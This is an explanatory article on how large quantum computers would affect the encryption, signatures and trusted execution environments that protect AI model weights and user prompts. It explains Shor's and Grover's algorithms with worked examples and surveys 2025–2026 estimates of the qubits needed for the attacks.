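# Quantum computing and the encryption and trusted hardware that protect AI models and data

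## What encryption and trusted execution environments do for AI

Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. Companies that run AI models use it to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the prompts and answers that pass between the model and its users. Anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy of the model. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of objects such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A large enough one would break the methods computers use to agree on keys and sign software. It would do much less damage to the method that encrypts the bulk of the data, so the risk to a given file or message depends largely on how its key was shared.

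A company trains a medical model and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. A user asks the model whether a new drug is safe with the antidepressant she already takes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes the same arrangement of model owner, data owner and service provider. Ideally, none of them has to trust the other two. The company wants to keep its weights from the cloud provider and the user. The user wants to keep her question from the company and the cloud provider. The cloud provider wants to assure both of them that it can't read the weights or the question.

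### Where the weights and the prompt are exposed

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, while a program works on it). According to a 2025 white paper from Cisco, the network-equipment maker, organizations have traditionally protected data at rest with disk or database encryption and data in transit with protocols such as TLS, which web browsers use for secure connections, but have had no safeguard for data in use.

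The weights are at rest in storage most of the time. The largest models in 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each fill two terabytes. The company encrypts the weights file before uploading it to the cloud provider's storage. It keeps the key in a key management service, a guarded program that holds keys and uses them only for callers its policy allows. When a rented server starts up, it copies the encrypted file and then has to get the key.

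A thief may not need to break the encryption to steal a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to give himself access, and has the service decrypt them.

The prompt is first in transit, from the user's phone to the server. It is later at rest only if the provider stores it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI commits to keeping no prompts or responses from eligible business customers after processing a request. It also describes an option, still in development in August 2026, in which OpenAI stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys.

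The server then needs both the weights and the prompt in readable form in its memory, because a model produces its answer through long chains of multiplications that combine the two. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI requires. A companion post, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, identifies two servers where a prompt to Claude has to be readable, the one that receives the request and splits the text into tokens and the one that runs the model.

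### One key for both sides

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The standard method, AES, splits the data into 16-byte blocks and puts each block through 10 to 14 rounds of substitution and mixing that depend on the key. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about a 1 followed by 77 zeros. After a quarter of a century of public study, nobody has found a much better way to recover a key than trying every value. Modern processors have circuits for AES and can encrypt gigabytes a second, which makes it the natural choice for a two-terabyte file.

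The difficulty with AES is getting the key to the other side. The company can set up its own key service in advance, but the user's phone and the server start with no shared key, and anyone along the network path could read a key that the phone sent unencrypted.

### Public keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and a matching private key that the owner keeps secret. Working out the private key from the public one takes more computation than anyone has available. The two common families are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a problem closer to the one in the following example.

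In a key exchange, two computers agree on a secret over an open network. For example, using small numbers, a phone and a server publicly agree on a prime, 23, and a base, 5. The phone picks a secret exponent, 7, and sends the remainder of 5^7 after division by 23, which is 17. The server picks 10 and sends the remainder of 5^10, which is 9. The phone then raises 9 to the power 7, the server raises 17 to the power 10, and both keep only the remainder. Both get 4, the shared secret, because each has in effect computed the remainder of 5^70. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 17 and 9, but needs one of the two exponents to arrive at 4.

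With numbers this small, a few trials will find an exponent. Real systems use primes of at least 2,048 bits or, far more often, points on an elliptic curve with secret numbers of about 256 bits. At those sizes, an ordinary computer running the best known attack would need longer than the age of the universe. Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers, would make finding these secrets practical.

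With a key exchange alone, the phone cannot verify who is at the other end. Someone who controls the wifi in a café could run one exchange with the phone and another with the server, and read everything in between. Digital signatures prevent this. They use a hash, a function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash, produces 256 bits from either a single sentence or two terabytes of model weights, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint. To sign a message, the server hashes it and combines the hash with its private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

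The phone still has to verify which public key belongs to the server. It does this with a certificate, a small file that ties a name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. The authority is an organisation whose public key came with the phone's software. The signatures usually form a short chain, in which the authority signs a certificate for an intermediary and the intermediary signs one for the server.

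When the user taps "send", the phone and the server set up a secure connection using TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. The phone sends its half of the key exchange. The server replies with its own half, its certificate, and a signature over the messages so far. The phone checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against its list of trusted authorities. Both sides run the shared number through a hash-based function to derive symmetric keys, normally for AES. These keys encrypt both the question about the antidepressant and the answer.

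Public-key methods handle only the key exchange at the start of a connection because they are slow and poorly suited to encrypting large amounts of data. RSA with a 2,048-bit key can encrypt at most 256 bytes at a time, and each operation takes far more computation than encrypting the same data with AES. However, an attacker who can break the key exchange gets the AES key without having to attack AES.

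Protecting the weights depends on a similar step. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the program on the rented server generates a new key pair and sends the public key to the key service, along with signed evidence of what the program is. The service checks the evidence, uses that public key to encrypt the key for the weights, then sends the encrypted key back. The two terabytes of weights are encrypted with AES, but the short key that decrypts them is protected by public-key cryptography as it crosses the network.

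### Keeping the cloud operator out

None of this protects data once it is in memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a Canadian AI developer, points out that in an ordinary hosted service the company that supplies the machines can read whatever is there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted, isolated memory. It shuts out the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) and the cloud operator's own administrators, even though they control the machine. A TEE is meant to stop outsiders from reading the data inside or altering the data or the code. The chip is also meant to issue an attestation, a signed report that lets a remote computer check what hardware and software it is dealing with. The operator can still switch the TEE off, and the user now has to trust the chip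 maker, because the report depends on its design and keys. AI services use TEEs on ordinary processors and, increasingly, on the graphics chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, describes one such service, which can summarise a user's unread messages or suggest wording. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics chips. The processor encrypts main memory with AES under keys that the operator's software never has access to, and an AES-encrypted channel protects data passing between the processor and the graphics chip. The user's phone checks the attestation before it sends any messages. It then opens a TLS 1.3 connection that ends inside the TEE, so Meta's routing machines handle only ciphertext.

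Graphics chips are less well protected. The H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the links between H100s that are used when a model is too big for one. Meta reasonably argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of these connections make them physically hard to tap, but this gives no cryptographic guarantee. Google's Private AI Compute service instead uses an AMD-based TEE for the processors and a hardened platform for Google's own AI chips. Google calls the platform's security comparable to that of a typical TEE.

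From 2024, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced its extension to Google's cloud, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips with their TEE features switched on. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires attestation to start from at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the key or code on which every later check depends. OpenAI is further behind. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that the company had begun testing a feature of this type with a small group of customers.

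In practice, TEEs often exclude the cloud operator less fully than their definition implies. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the leading cloud providers' TEE products and found that all the major providers kept control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also intervened in the attestation process. Customers of these products therefore still have to trust the cloud operator, at least in part.

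Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two break-ins involving ordinary mistakes at small AI providers that sell TEE-based privacy. At Phala, the server that attackers reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE hardware worked as intended, but the model-serving program inside it had an administrative route with no password. In November 2026 an attacker got in through a bug in another component and ran malicious code there. By Miller's account, neither attack broke any cryptography. This year, errors like these are a greater threat to a company's model weights than a quantum computer is.

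### Qubits

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of the two, described by an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1. Measuring the qubit yields 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and erases the original amplitudes. A set of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^n possible strings of n bits, and a single operation can change all of them. Contrary to popular belief, a quantum computer cannot try every key at once and read off the right one, because measurement returns only one string. If all 2^256 keys have amplitudes of equal size, that string is a random key. A useful algorithm has to make the right answer likely before anyone measures. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, which makes this possible. If two paths lead to the same wrong answer with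 amplitudes of +½ and −½, they cancel, and the machine never gives that answer. Cancelling all the wrong answers together, and quickly, requires a problem with some regularity in it. In the key exchange above, the remainders of 5, 5^2, 5^3 and so on after division by 23 repeat every 22 steps. Shor's algorithm exploits cycles of this kind, but nobody has found anything comparable in AES.

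## How a quantum computer breaks public-key cryptography

Peter Shor, a researcher at AT&T, presented the attack in 1994, when nobody knew how to build a quantum computer. His full paper, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, contains two algorithms. One splits a large number into its prime factors, which breaks RSA. The other finds the secret exponents in a key exchange, which breaks Diffie-Hellman (the method in the earlier example with 23 and 5) and elliptic-curve cryptography. Both work by finding how a sequence of numbers repeats. Against AES and the common hash functions, the best general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which offers a much smaller speedup.

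### From factors to a period

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key almost instantly, then decrypt messages meant for the owner and forge the owner's signature. The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, needs about 2^112 operations to factor a 2,048-bit N, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026).

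A quantum attacker first picks a random number a smaller than N. If a and N have a common factor other than 1, the attacker already has one of the primes, but with a 2,048-bit N this practically never happens. Otherwise, the remainders of 1, a, a^2, a^3 and so on after division by N (written a^x mod N) eventually return to 1 and repeat in a cycle. The length of that cycle is called the period, r.

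The tutorial *Shor's Algorithm for Factoring Large Integers*, by Lavor, Manssur and Portugal, works through the case N = 21 and a = 2. The first seven powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and their remainders when divided by 21 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, so the period is 6.

This gives the factors because 2^6 − 1, or 63, has to be a multiple of 21. It equals (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, so each must share a prime factor with 21. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

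Some choices of a fail. With N = 21, the choice a = 4 has a period of 3, which can't be halved. The choice a = 5 has a period of 6, but 5^3 leaves a remainder of 20, so 5^3 + 1 is a multiple of 21 and the method finds only the divisors 1 and 21. Shor shows that when N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the choices work. After a failure, the attacker picks another a.

Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the factors of N can be found from the period, but the period itself was hard to find. For a 2,048-bit N, it usually has hundreds of digits, so no computer could step through the whole cycle. Finding the period is the only part of the attack that needs a quantum computer.

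### How the quantum computer finds the period

The machine uses two groups of qubits, called registers. The first must hold numbers up to at least N^2. For N = 21 that takes nine qubits, which hold the values from 0 to 511. The second register has five qubits, enough to hold any remainder after division by 21.

The machine first puts the nine qubits into a superposition of all 512 values of x, with equal amplitudes. It then computes 2^x mod 21 in the second register. This pairs every x with its remainder, so 0 is paired with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on until the remainder returns to 1 at x = 6. Measuring both registers at this point would return one random pair, which the attacker could have computed by hand.

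Suppose instead that the machine measures only the second register and gets 2. This measurement is optional, but it makes the rest easier to follow. The first register then holds a superposition of the values of x that give a remainder of 2, which are 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 511. These 86 values are 6 apart, and that spacing is the answer. However, measuring the first register returns only one of them, perhaps 205. A second run would probably produce a list with a different starting point, so comparing values from several runs doesn't reveal the spacing either.

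The quantum Fourier transform removes the starting point. It gives each possible output y a new amplitude, the sum of one contribution from every x on the list. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, but more generally they are arrows that can point in any direction on a plane. The contribution from x is an arrow rotated by xy/512 of a full turn. Each step along the list raises x by 6, so the arrow rotates by another 6y/512 of a turn.

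For y = 85, that is 510/512 of a turn, which almost brings the arrow back to where it was. All 86 arrows lie within about a third of a turn of each other and add up to a long arrow. For y = 40, it is 240/512 of a turn, or nearly half, so each arrow almost cancels the one before. The chance of reading 85 is about 11%, and the chance of reading 40 is about one in 63,000. The likely outputs all lie at or next to the multiples of 512/6, which are 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427 after rounding. A different starting point would rotate all the arrows by the same angle, which doesn't change the probabilities.

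An ordinary computer then calculates the period from the quantum computer's output. If the output is 85, then 85/512 should be close to a fraction whose denominator is the period. Dividing 512 by 85 gives 6 and a small remainder, so the fraction is 1/6 and the period is 6. The attacker confirms this by checking that 2^6 = 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For larger numbers, the attacker uses the method of continued fractions, repeating this division to find the best fraction with a denominator smaller than N.

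A reading of 0 contains no information, so the attacker has to run the machine again. A reading of 171 is close to 1/3 of 512 and gives a candidate period of 3, which is wrong because 2^3 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 1. Lavor and colleagues rerun the quantum step in this case, and put the chance of success within two rounds at about 55%. Shor recommends also testing small multiples of the candidate period, which takes almost no extra computation. In this example 3 × 2 = 6 works, and testing multiples raises the success rate of a single run to roughly five in six.

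### Where the cost lies

Creating the superposition takes one gate (an elementary operation on one or a few qubits) for each qubit in the first register. The Fourier transform also takes fairly little computation. For a 2,048-bit N, the first register has about 4,096 qubits and the standard circuit for the transform has about eight million gates, most of which make rotations so small that the machine can leave them out.

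Most of the attack's operations go into computing a^x mod N. Gidney (2025) explains in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* that the circuit performs one multiplication for each qubit of x, and each multiplication takes effect only where that qubit is 1. RSA-2048 therefore requires about 4,096 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers. The multiplications must be reversible because quantum gates can't discard information, and any intermediate results left in spare qubits would spoil the interference. Circuit designers therefore build the arithmetic largely from Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, and measure an attack's length mainly by the number of these gates.

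The number 21 is much harder to factor on a quantum computer than 15. A 2001 experiment factored 15 with a circuit equivalent to 21 two-qubit gates, while Gidney's circuit for factoring 21 needs 2,405. Factoring 15 is unusually easy because, with a = 2, six of the eight multiplications are by 1 and the circuit can skip them, whereas the circuit for 21 can't skip any. As of August 2025, Gidney knew of no experiment that had factored 21 without simplifications that amount to knowing the factors beforehand.

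### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

In the Diffie-Hellman example, the phone kept the exponent 7 secret and sent 17, the remainder of 5^7 after division by 23. Finding the exponent from 5, 23 and 17 is the discrete logarithm problem. The attacker already knows that the remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so finding that period wouldn't help. The attacker needs a function whose period depends on the secret exponent.

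To find the secret, s, the attacker uses a function of two numbers, f(u, v) = 5^u × 17^(−v) mod 23, where the minus sign means dividing by 17 instead of multiplying. Because 17 equals 5^s mod 23, the function equals 5^(u − sv) mod 23, so its value stays the same whenever u increases by s and v by 1. For instance, f(0, 0), f(7, 1) and f(14, 2) are all 1. If the attacker could plot the function on a grid, equal values would lie along sloping lines, and their slope would reveal s.

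The quantum computer puts u and v into superposition in two registers, computes f in a third, and applies a Fourier transform to each of the first two. It then measures those two registers and gets the numbers c and d. Apart from some rounding, cs + d is a multiple of 22. If c is 3 and d is 1, the attacker needs an s below 22 for which 3s + 1 is a multiple of 22, and only 7 fits. The attacker then raises the server's public number, 9, to the power 7 and gets 4, the same shared secret as the phone.

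Shor points out that this method uses very few properties of ordinary multiplication. The attacker needs to know the cycle's length and have a fast way to combine two elements and to undo the combination. Points on an elliptic curve meet both conditions. A geometric rule "adds" two points to produce a third. The private key is a number s, and the public key is the result of adding a published base point to itself s times. Replacing multiplication with point addition lets the attacker recover s. The attack works on elliptic-curve signatures as well as key exchange, because both derive the public key from the private key in the same way.

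Elliptic curves became popular because the number field sieve doesn't work on them. The best attack on a 256-bit curve takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps, so these short keys are harder for it to break than 2,048-bit RSA keys. They are easier for a quantum computer to break, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on the length of the numbers. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, note that elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller machine can break them.

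Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, but the machine needed to break them is not proportionally smaller, because adding two points on a curve takes more work than a single multiplication of numbers of that length. Published designs need about 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits for a 256-bit curve and 1,400 for RSA-2048, but the attack on the curve would take minutes and the attack on RSA would take days. Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret and published only a cryptographic proof that they have them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) has since publicly described an independent design that needs comparable resources for each point addition.

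The attacker can also do part of the work in advance. The first half of the computation involves only the curve's published base point, which is the same for every user. According to Babbush and colleagues, a machine could complete this half beforehand, then finish in half the usual time once the victim's public key appears.

### Why longer keys do not help

Lengthening an RSA key protects it well against ordinary computers. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits raises the number of operations needed for factoring from about 2^112 to about 2^128, a factor of 65,000. But the number of steps in Shor's algorithm, with ordinary long multiplication, grows only with the cube of the key length, so a quantum attacker needs only about 3.4 times as many steps for the longer key. In the estimates that Żarski and colleagues collect, the number of logical qubits rises by 46%.

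To make the quantum attack a million times more work, the owner would need a key 100 times as long, or about 200,000 bits. The work of decrypting or signing with an RSA private key also grows with roughly the cube of its length, so each signature would take the owner about a million times as long. In *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) answers "No" when asked whether larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys can address the threat, and adds that these are the main algorithms that need replacing.

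### Grover's algorithm and AES

An attacker who knows part of an encrypted file, such as a standard header, can test any AES key by checking whether it turns the known text into the encrypted text. An ordinary computer has to try half of the possible keys on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm finds the right key in roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys.

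For example, in a search among four keys, each key starts with an amplitude of ½, so a measurement would find the right one with a probability of ¼. The machine tests all four in superposition and flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. The amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼. A second operation reflects each amplitude about this average, moving it the same distance to the other side. The amplitudes of the three wrong keys go from ½ to 0, and that of the right key goes from −½ to 1. A measurement now returns the right key with certainty.

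With more keys, the machine has to repeat the two operations many times. An AES-128 key is one of 2^128, so the right one starts with an amplitude of 2^−64, and each early round adds about twice that. In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka gives the number of rounds as about π/4 times the square root of the number of keys, which is roughly 2^64 for AES-128 and 2^128 for AES-256. Further rounds make the amplitude shrink again. Zalka also proves that no quantum algorithm limited to testing keys can do better. The proof doesn't rule out a faster attack that exploits some weakness inside AES.

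The rounds have to run one after another, because each starts from the amplitudes that the last one left. If M machines divide the keys equally, the search time falls only by a factor of the square root of M. Making the search 100 times faster takes 10,000 machines, which together do 100 times as much work as one machine would alone. Zalka shows that this is close to the best possible, even if the machines share quantum states. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) describes a better way to divide the search, but the slight improvement becomes negligible for large searches.

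### Are 128-bit keys long enough?

Many accounts summarise Grover's algorithm as halving the length of a key. Schneier uses this rule in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* to conclude that a 256-bit key would be as strong against a quantum computer as a 128-bit key is against an ordinary one. By the same rule, AES-128 would be only as strong as a 64-bit key, which is too weak.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda disputes the rule in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. He explains that a 64-bit key is weak because ordinary computers can divide the search among themselves with no loss of efficiency. One processor testing a key every five nanoseconds would need about 3,000 years to try every key, but 65,536 processors would need 16 days. The same number of quantum computers would speed up a Grover search only 256-fold.

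Valsorda then estimates the attack on AES-128, assuming one microsecond per gate and a very efficient circuit in which each round of the search takes 232 gates in sequence. At that speed, one machine would run for about 100 million years. Finishing in ten years would take about 140 trillion machines with 724 logical qubits each. A machine able to break RSA-2048 would have enough qubits to run this search, but it would take far too long to finish.

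Breaking AES-128 would take about 2^68 (roughly 300 billion billion) times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, measured in gates multiplied by qubits. Valsorda's ratio of 2^78.5 somewhat overstates the difference because it multiplies gates by qubits for AES but counts only gates for the curve.

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, which the US standards institute wrote for judging replacement algorithms, reaches a similar result. It limits the number of gates an attacker can run in sequence and estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2^170 quantum gates divided by that limit. With a limit of 2^40, about what the quantum computers NIST envisioned could run in a year, the attack takes 2^130 quantum gates. An ordinary search takes 2^143 ordinary gates, but NIST notes that a quantum gate could cost billions or trillions of times as much as an ordinary one. At those prices,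 a one-year Grover search would be more expensive than trying the keys on ordinary computers. NIST requires replacement algorithms to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which Germany's federal security office also still recommends for new systems.

The NSA requires more, allowing only AES-256 for data at every classification level and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing in its approved suite, CNSA 2.0. Stern (2026), in slides describing the suite, expected no major revisions during the transition. The rules apply to US national security systems, and the NSA explicitly avoids recommending them to anyone else. Valsorda doubts that Grover's algorithm is the reason for the longer key, because the agency's earlier suite already required 256-bit strength for top-secret data. If the agency believed that quantum computers halve the strength of a key, AES-256 would fall short of that level too. This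 is an inference about the agency's motives, but it fits the requirements well.

Valsorda and NIST have a much stronger case about how much computation the attack requires. Changing their conclusion would take a new weakness in AES, because better Grover circuits could hardly reduce the computation enough. By Valsorda's count, circuit designers have reduced it by a factor of about 180 since 2015, and even a circuit of one gate on one qubit would reduce it only by another factor of about 170,000.

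A company encrypting its model weights for the first time can reasonably choose AES-256 anyway, since it uses only 14 rounds to AES-128's 10. Replacing AES-128 where it is already in use is much less urgent than replacing RSA and elliptic curves. This applies to AMD's and Intel's TEEs, which use AES-128 in protecting memory. In the 2026 talk *Q-Day survival guide*, Red Hat engineer Savage describes their use of AES-128 as a failure to comply with CNSA 2.0, not as a vulnerability.

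Like AES, the SHA-2 family of hash functions, which includes SHA-256, would still be hard to break with a quantum computer. Constructing a file to match a given SHA-256 fingerprint would take about 2^128 rounds of Grover's algorithm. Finding any two files with the same fingerprint is easier, but NIST estimates that it would take about 2^146 ordinary gates for a 256-bit hash from the newer SHA-3 family, and it treats SHA-256 as equally strong. An attacker who wants to pass off altered software as genuine would find it easier to break the signature on the hash.

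The table lists the methods that current systems depend on and what a large quantum computer would do to each.

| Method | Main use | Quantum attack | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures, certificates, sending keys | Shor's algorithm for factoring | No, at any practical key length |
| Diffie-Hellman | Key exchange | Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms | No, at any practical key length |
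| Elliptic curves | Key exchange and signatures | Shor's algorithm with point addition | No, and a smaller machine is enough |
| AES-128 | Encrypting data | Grover's algorithm, about 2^64 rounds in sequence | Yes, according to NIST and Valsorda, but CNSA 2.0 excludes it |
| AES-256 | Encrypting data | Grover's algorithm, about 2^128 rounds in sequence | Yes |
| SHA-2 | Fingerprints of files and messages | Grover's algorithm, about 2^128 rounds to match a SHA-256 fingerprint | Yes, but CNSA 2.0 requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

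## How large a quantum computer the attack needs

The main designs published in 2025 and 2026 for breaking real keys need about 10,000 to 900,000 physical qubits, with run times from 18 minutes to more than a century. The circuits in the previous section use logical qubits, which hardly ever fail, but most of these designs assume that a physical qubit fails in about one operation in a thousand. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes several billion Toffoli gates, so most of the physical qubits are used to correct errors.

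### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing it three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, the vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which happens about three times in a million.

A quantum computer can't copy the unknown state of a qubit, and reading the qubit to check for errors would erase its amplitudes. One type of error, a bit flip, swaps the amplitudes of 0 and 1. Another, a phase flip, reverses the sign of the amplitude of 1, which would spoil the cancellations that Shor's algorithm relies on. Every other error on a single qubit is a combination of these two, so correcting both is enough.

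Quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and measures only comparisons between them. These comparisons can show whether neighbouring qubits agree without revealing any qubit's value. In the surface code, the most studied method, the data qubits form a square grid with d qubits on each side. Almost as many extra qubits sit between them to make the comparisons, and each interacts with at most four neighbours. Half of the extra qubits check for bit flips and half for phase flips. The machine repeats all the checks in every cycle, and an ordinary computer runs a program called the decoder to work out which errors most likely occurred. One such grid, called a patch, uses about 2d^2 physical qubits, including the extra ones, to hold one logical qubit.

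The number d is called the distance. It is the length of the shortest chain of errors that can cross the grid and change the logical qubit without triggering any check. As long as fewer than half of the qubits in a chain are wrong, the decoder can still find the right correction. A logical error therefore takes at least (d + 1)/2 physical errors in unlucky places, and this number is the exponent in a common rule of thumb:

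p_L ≈ 0.1 × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p_L is the chance of a logical error in one cycle, p is the error rate of the physical operations, and p_th is the threshold, which is about 1% for the surface code. A bigger grid makes logical errors rarer if p is below the threshold, but more frequent if p is above it, because the added qubits then introduce more errors than the checks can remove.

### A worked example

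The attack by Babbush and colleagues on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs 1,200 logical qubits. If p is 0.001 and p_th is 0.01, their ratio is one tenth. At a distance of 25, the exponent is 13, so the logical error rate is 0.1 × 10^−13, or 10^−14, per cycle. Each logical qubit takes 2 × 25^2 = 1,250 physical qubits, so 1,200 of them take 1.5 million.

The error rate has to be this low because the machine has many chances to fail. At a million cycles a second, a 23-minute run has about 1.4 billion cycles. Across 1,200 logical qubits, that makes 1.7 trillion chances, so an error rate of 10^−14 would spoil fewer than 2% of runs. RSA takes longer to break. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, Gidney (2025) plans runs of about 12 hours with up to 1,600 logical qubits, or 69 trillion chances. An error rate of 10^−14 would spoil half of those runs, so he aims for 10^−15,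 which would spoil about 7%. By the rule of thumb, this would take a distance of 27, but Gidney's more detailed projection is that 25 is enough.

The 1.5 million qubits only store data. The surface code can perform some gates with little overhead, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared qubits, known as magic states. Preparing these accurately requires a separate area of the machine, called a factory.

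### How the estimates fell below a million

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate for breaking RSA-2048 at a billion physical qubits. *Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), a commentary on a later design, gives a lower figure for that year, about 220 million, from a paper by Fowler and colleagues. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million, and Gidney's 2025 design needs 897,864. The 2019 and 2025 estimates both assume that gates fail once in a thousand operations, each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a square grid, a cycle takes one microsecond, and the control system takes 10 microseconds to process a measurement and respond.

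Much of the saving comes from the algorithm. According to Żarski and colleagues, the 2019 design used about 6,190 logical qubits and the 2025 design uses about 1,400. Older circuits kept a full 2,048-bit number in qubits while multiplying. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher designed a circuit that avoids this. It computes the remainders of the big product after division by many small primes, one prime at a time, and adds each one's contribution to a running total. Gidney uses 21-bit primes and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the total. The result is approximate but repeats closely enough for the machine to find the period.

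He also shortens the first register from 4,096 qubits to 1,280, using a method by Ekerå and Håstad. Each run then reveals only part of the answer, so the attack takes about nine runs.

The 1,280 logical qubits of that register are idle most of the time. Gidney stores them in patches that share additional checks, so each takes 430 physical qubits, or 550,400 in total. Ordinary patches at his code distance take 1,352 each, including the space he leaves around them, so the register would have needed 1.73 million. Another 131 logical qubits are in active use and take 177,112 physical qubits. The remaining 170,352 physical qubits are used for workspace and six magic-state factories. Each factory covers 12 patches, compared with 120 in the 2019 design, because a newer technique grows fairly accurate magic states inside a single patch.

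The smaller 2025 design would take about five days, which Gidney rounds up to a week, compared with eight hours for the 2019 design. Babbush and colleagues use the same dense storage for the elliptic curve. Their computation is much shorter and needs less protection against errors, so they estimate fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

### Denser codes and one-sided errors

Gidney sees no way to reduce his figure another tenfold without changing the assumptions about the hardware. The designs that need far fewer qubits all change those assumptions.

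Most of these estimates assume that distant qubits can interact. This allows the use of quantum LDPC codes, in which one block of physical qubits holds many logical ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of 5,278 data qubits that holds 1,480 logical qubits at a code distance of up to 24. The surface code would need about 850,000 data qubits to hold as many at that distance. In the paper's design, the qubits are single atoms held by laser beams, which can move any atom to any other. It is hard to operate on one logical qubit in a shared block, so the design moves a few logical qubits at a time to a smaller processing block and back, which makes every gate slow.

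*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses a related code to attack RSA-2048. Iceberg Quantum, the company behind the design, first estimated that a one-month attack would need about 98,000 physical qubits. According to *Pinnacle Architecture*, Iceberg released new estimates on October 22, 2026. The attack would take 3.7 days with 72,000 qubits, or 5.0 days with 99,000 qubits on superconducting chips, whose connections are fixed when the chip is made.

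The French company Alice & Bob builds superconducting "cat qubits", which store their state in a microwave field. Adding photons to the field makes one kind of error, the bit flip, exponentially rarer, while the other kind, the phase flip, increases only in proportion to the number of photons. The machine then mainly has to correct phase flips, which it can do with a line of qubits instead of a grid. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) combines cat qubits with a denser code and estimates that 22,593 qubits would factor an RSA-2048 number in 3.14 days.

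IonQ, an American company, uses electrically charged atoms (ions), which can also move around the machine. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attacking a 256-bit curve would take 19,397 ions and 25.7 days per attempt. *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer* (2023) lists a 2022 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 in ten days would take 650 million ions. The two estimates are for different kinds of encryption, but most of the drop in the number of ions comes from better error-correcting codes and circuits.

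| Source | Target | Qubit type | Physical qubits | Run time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
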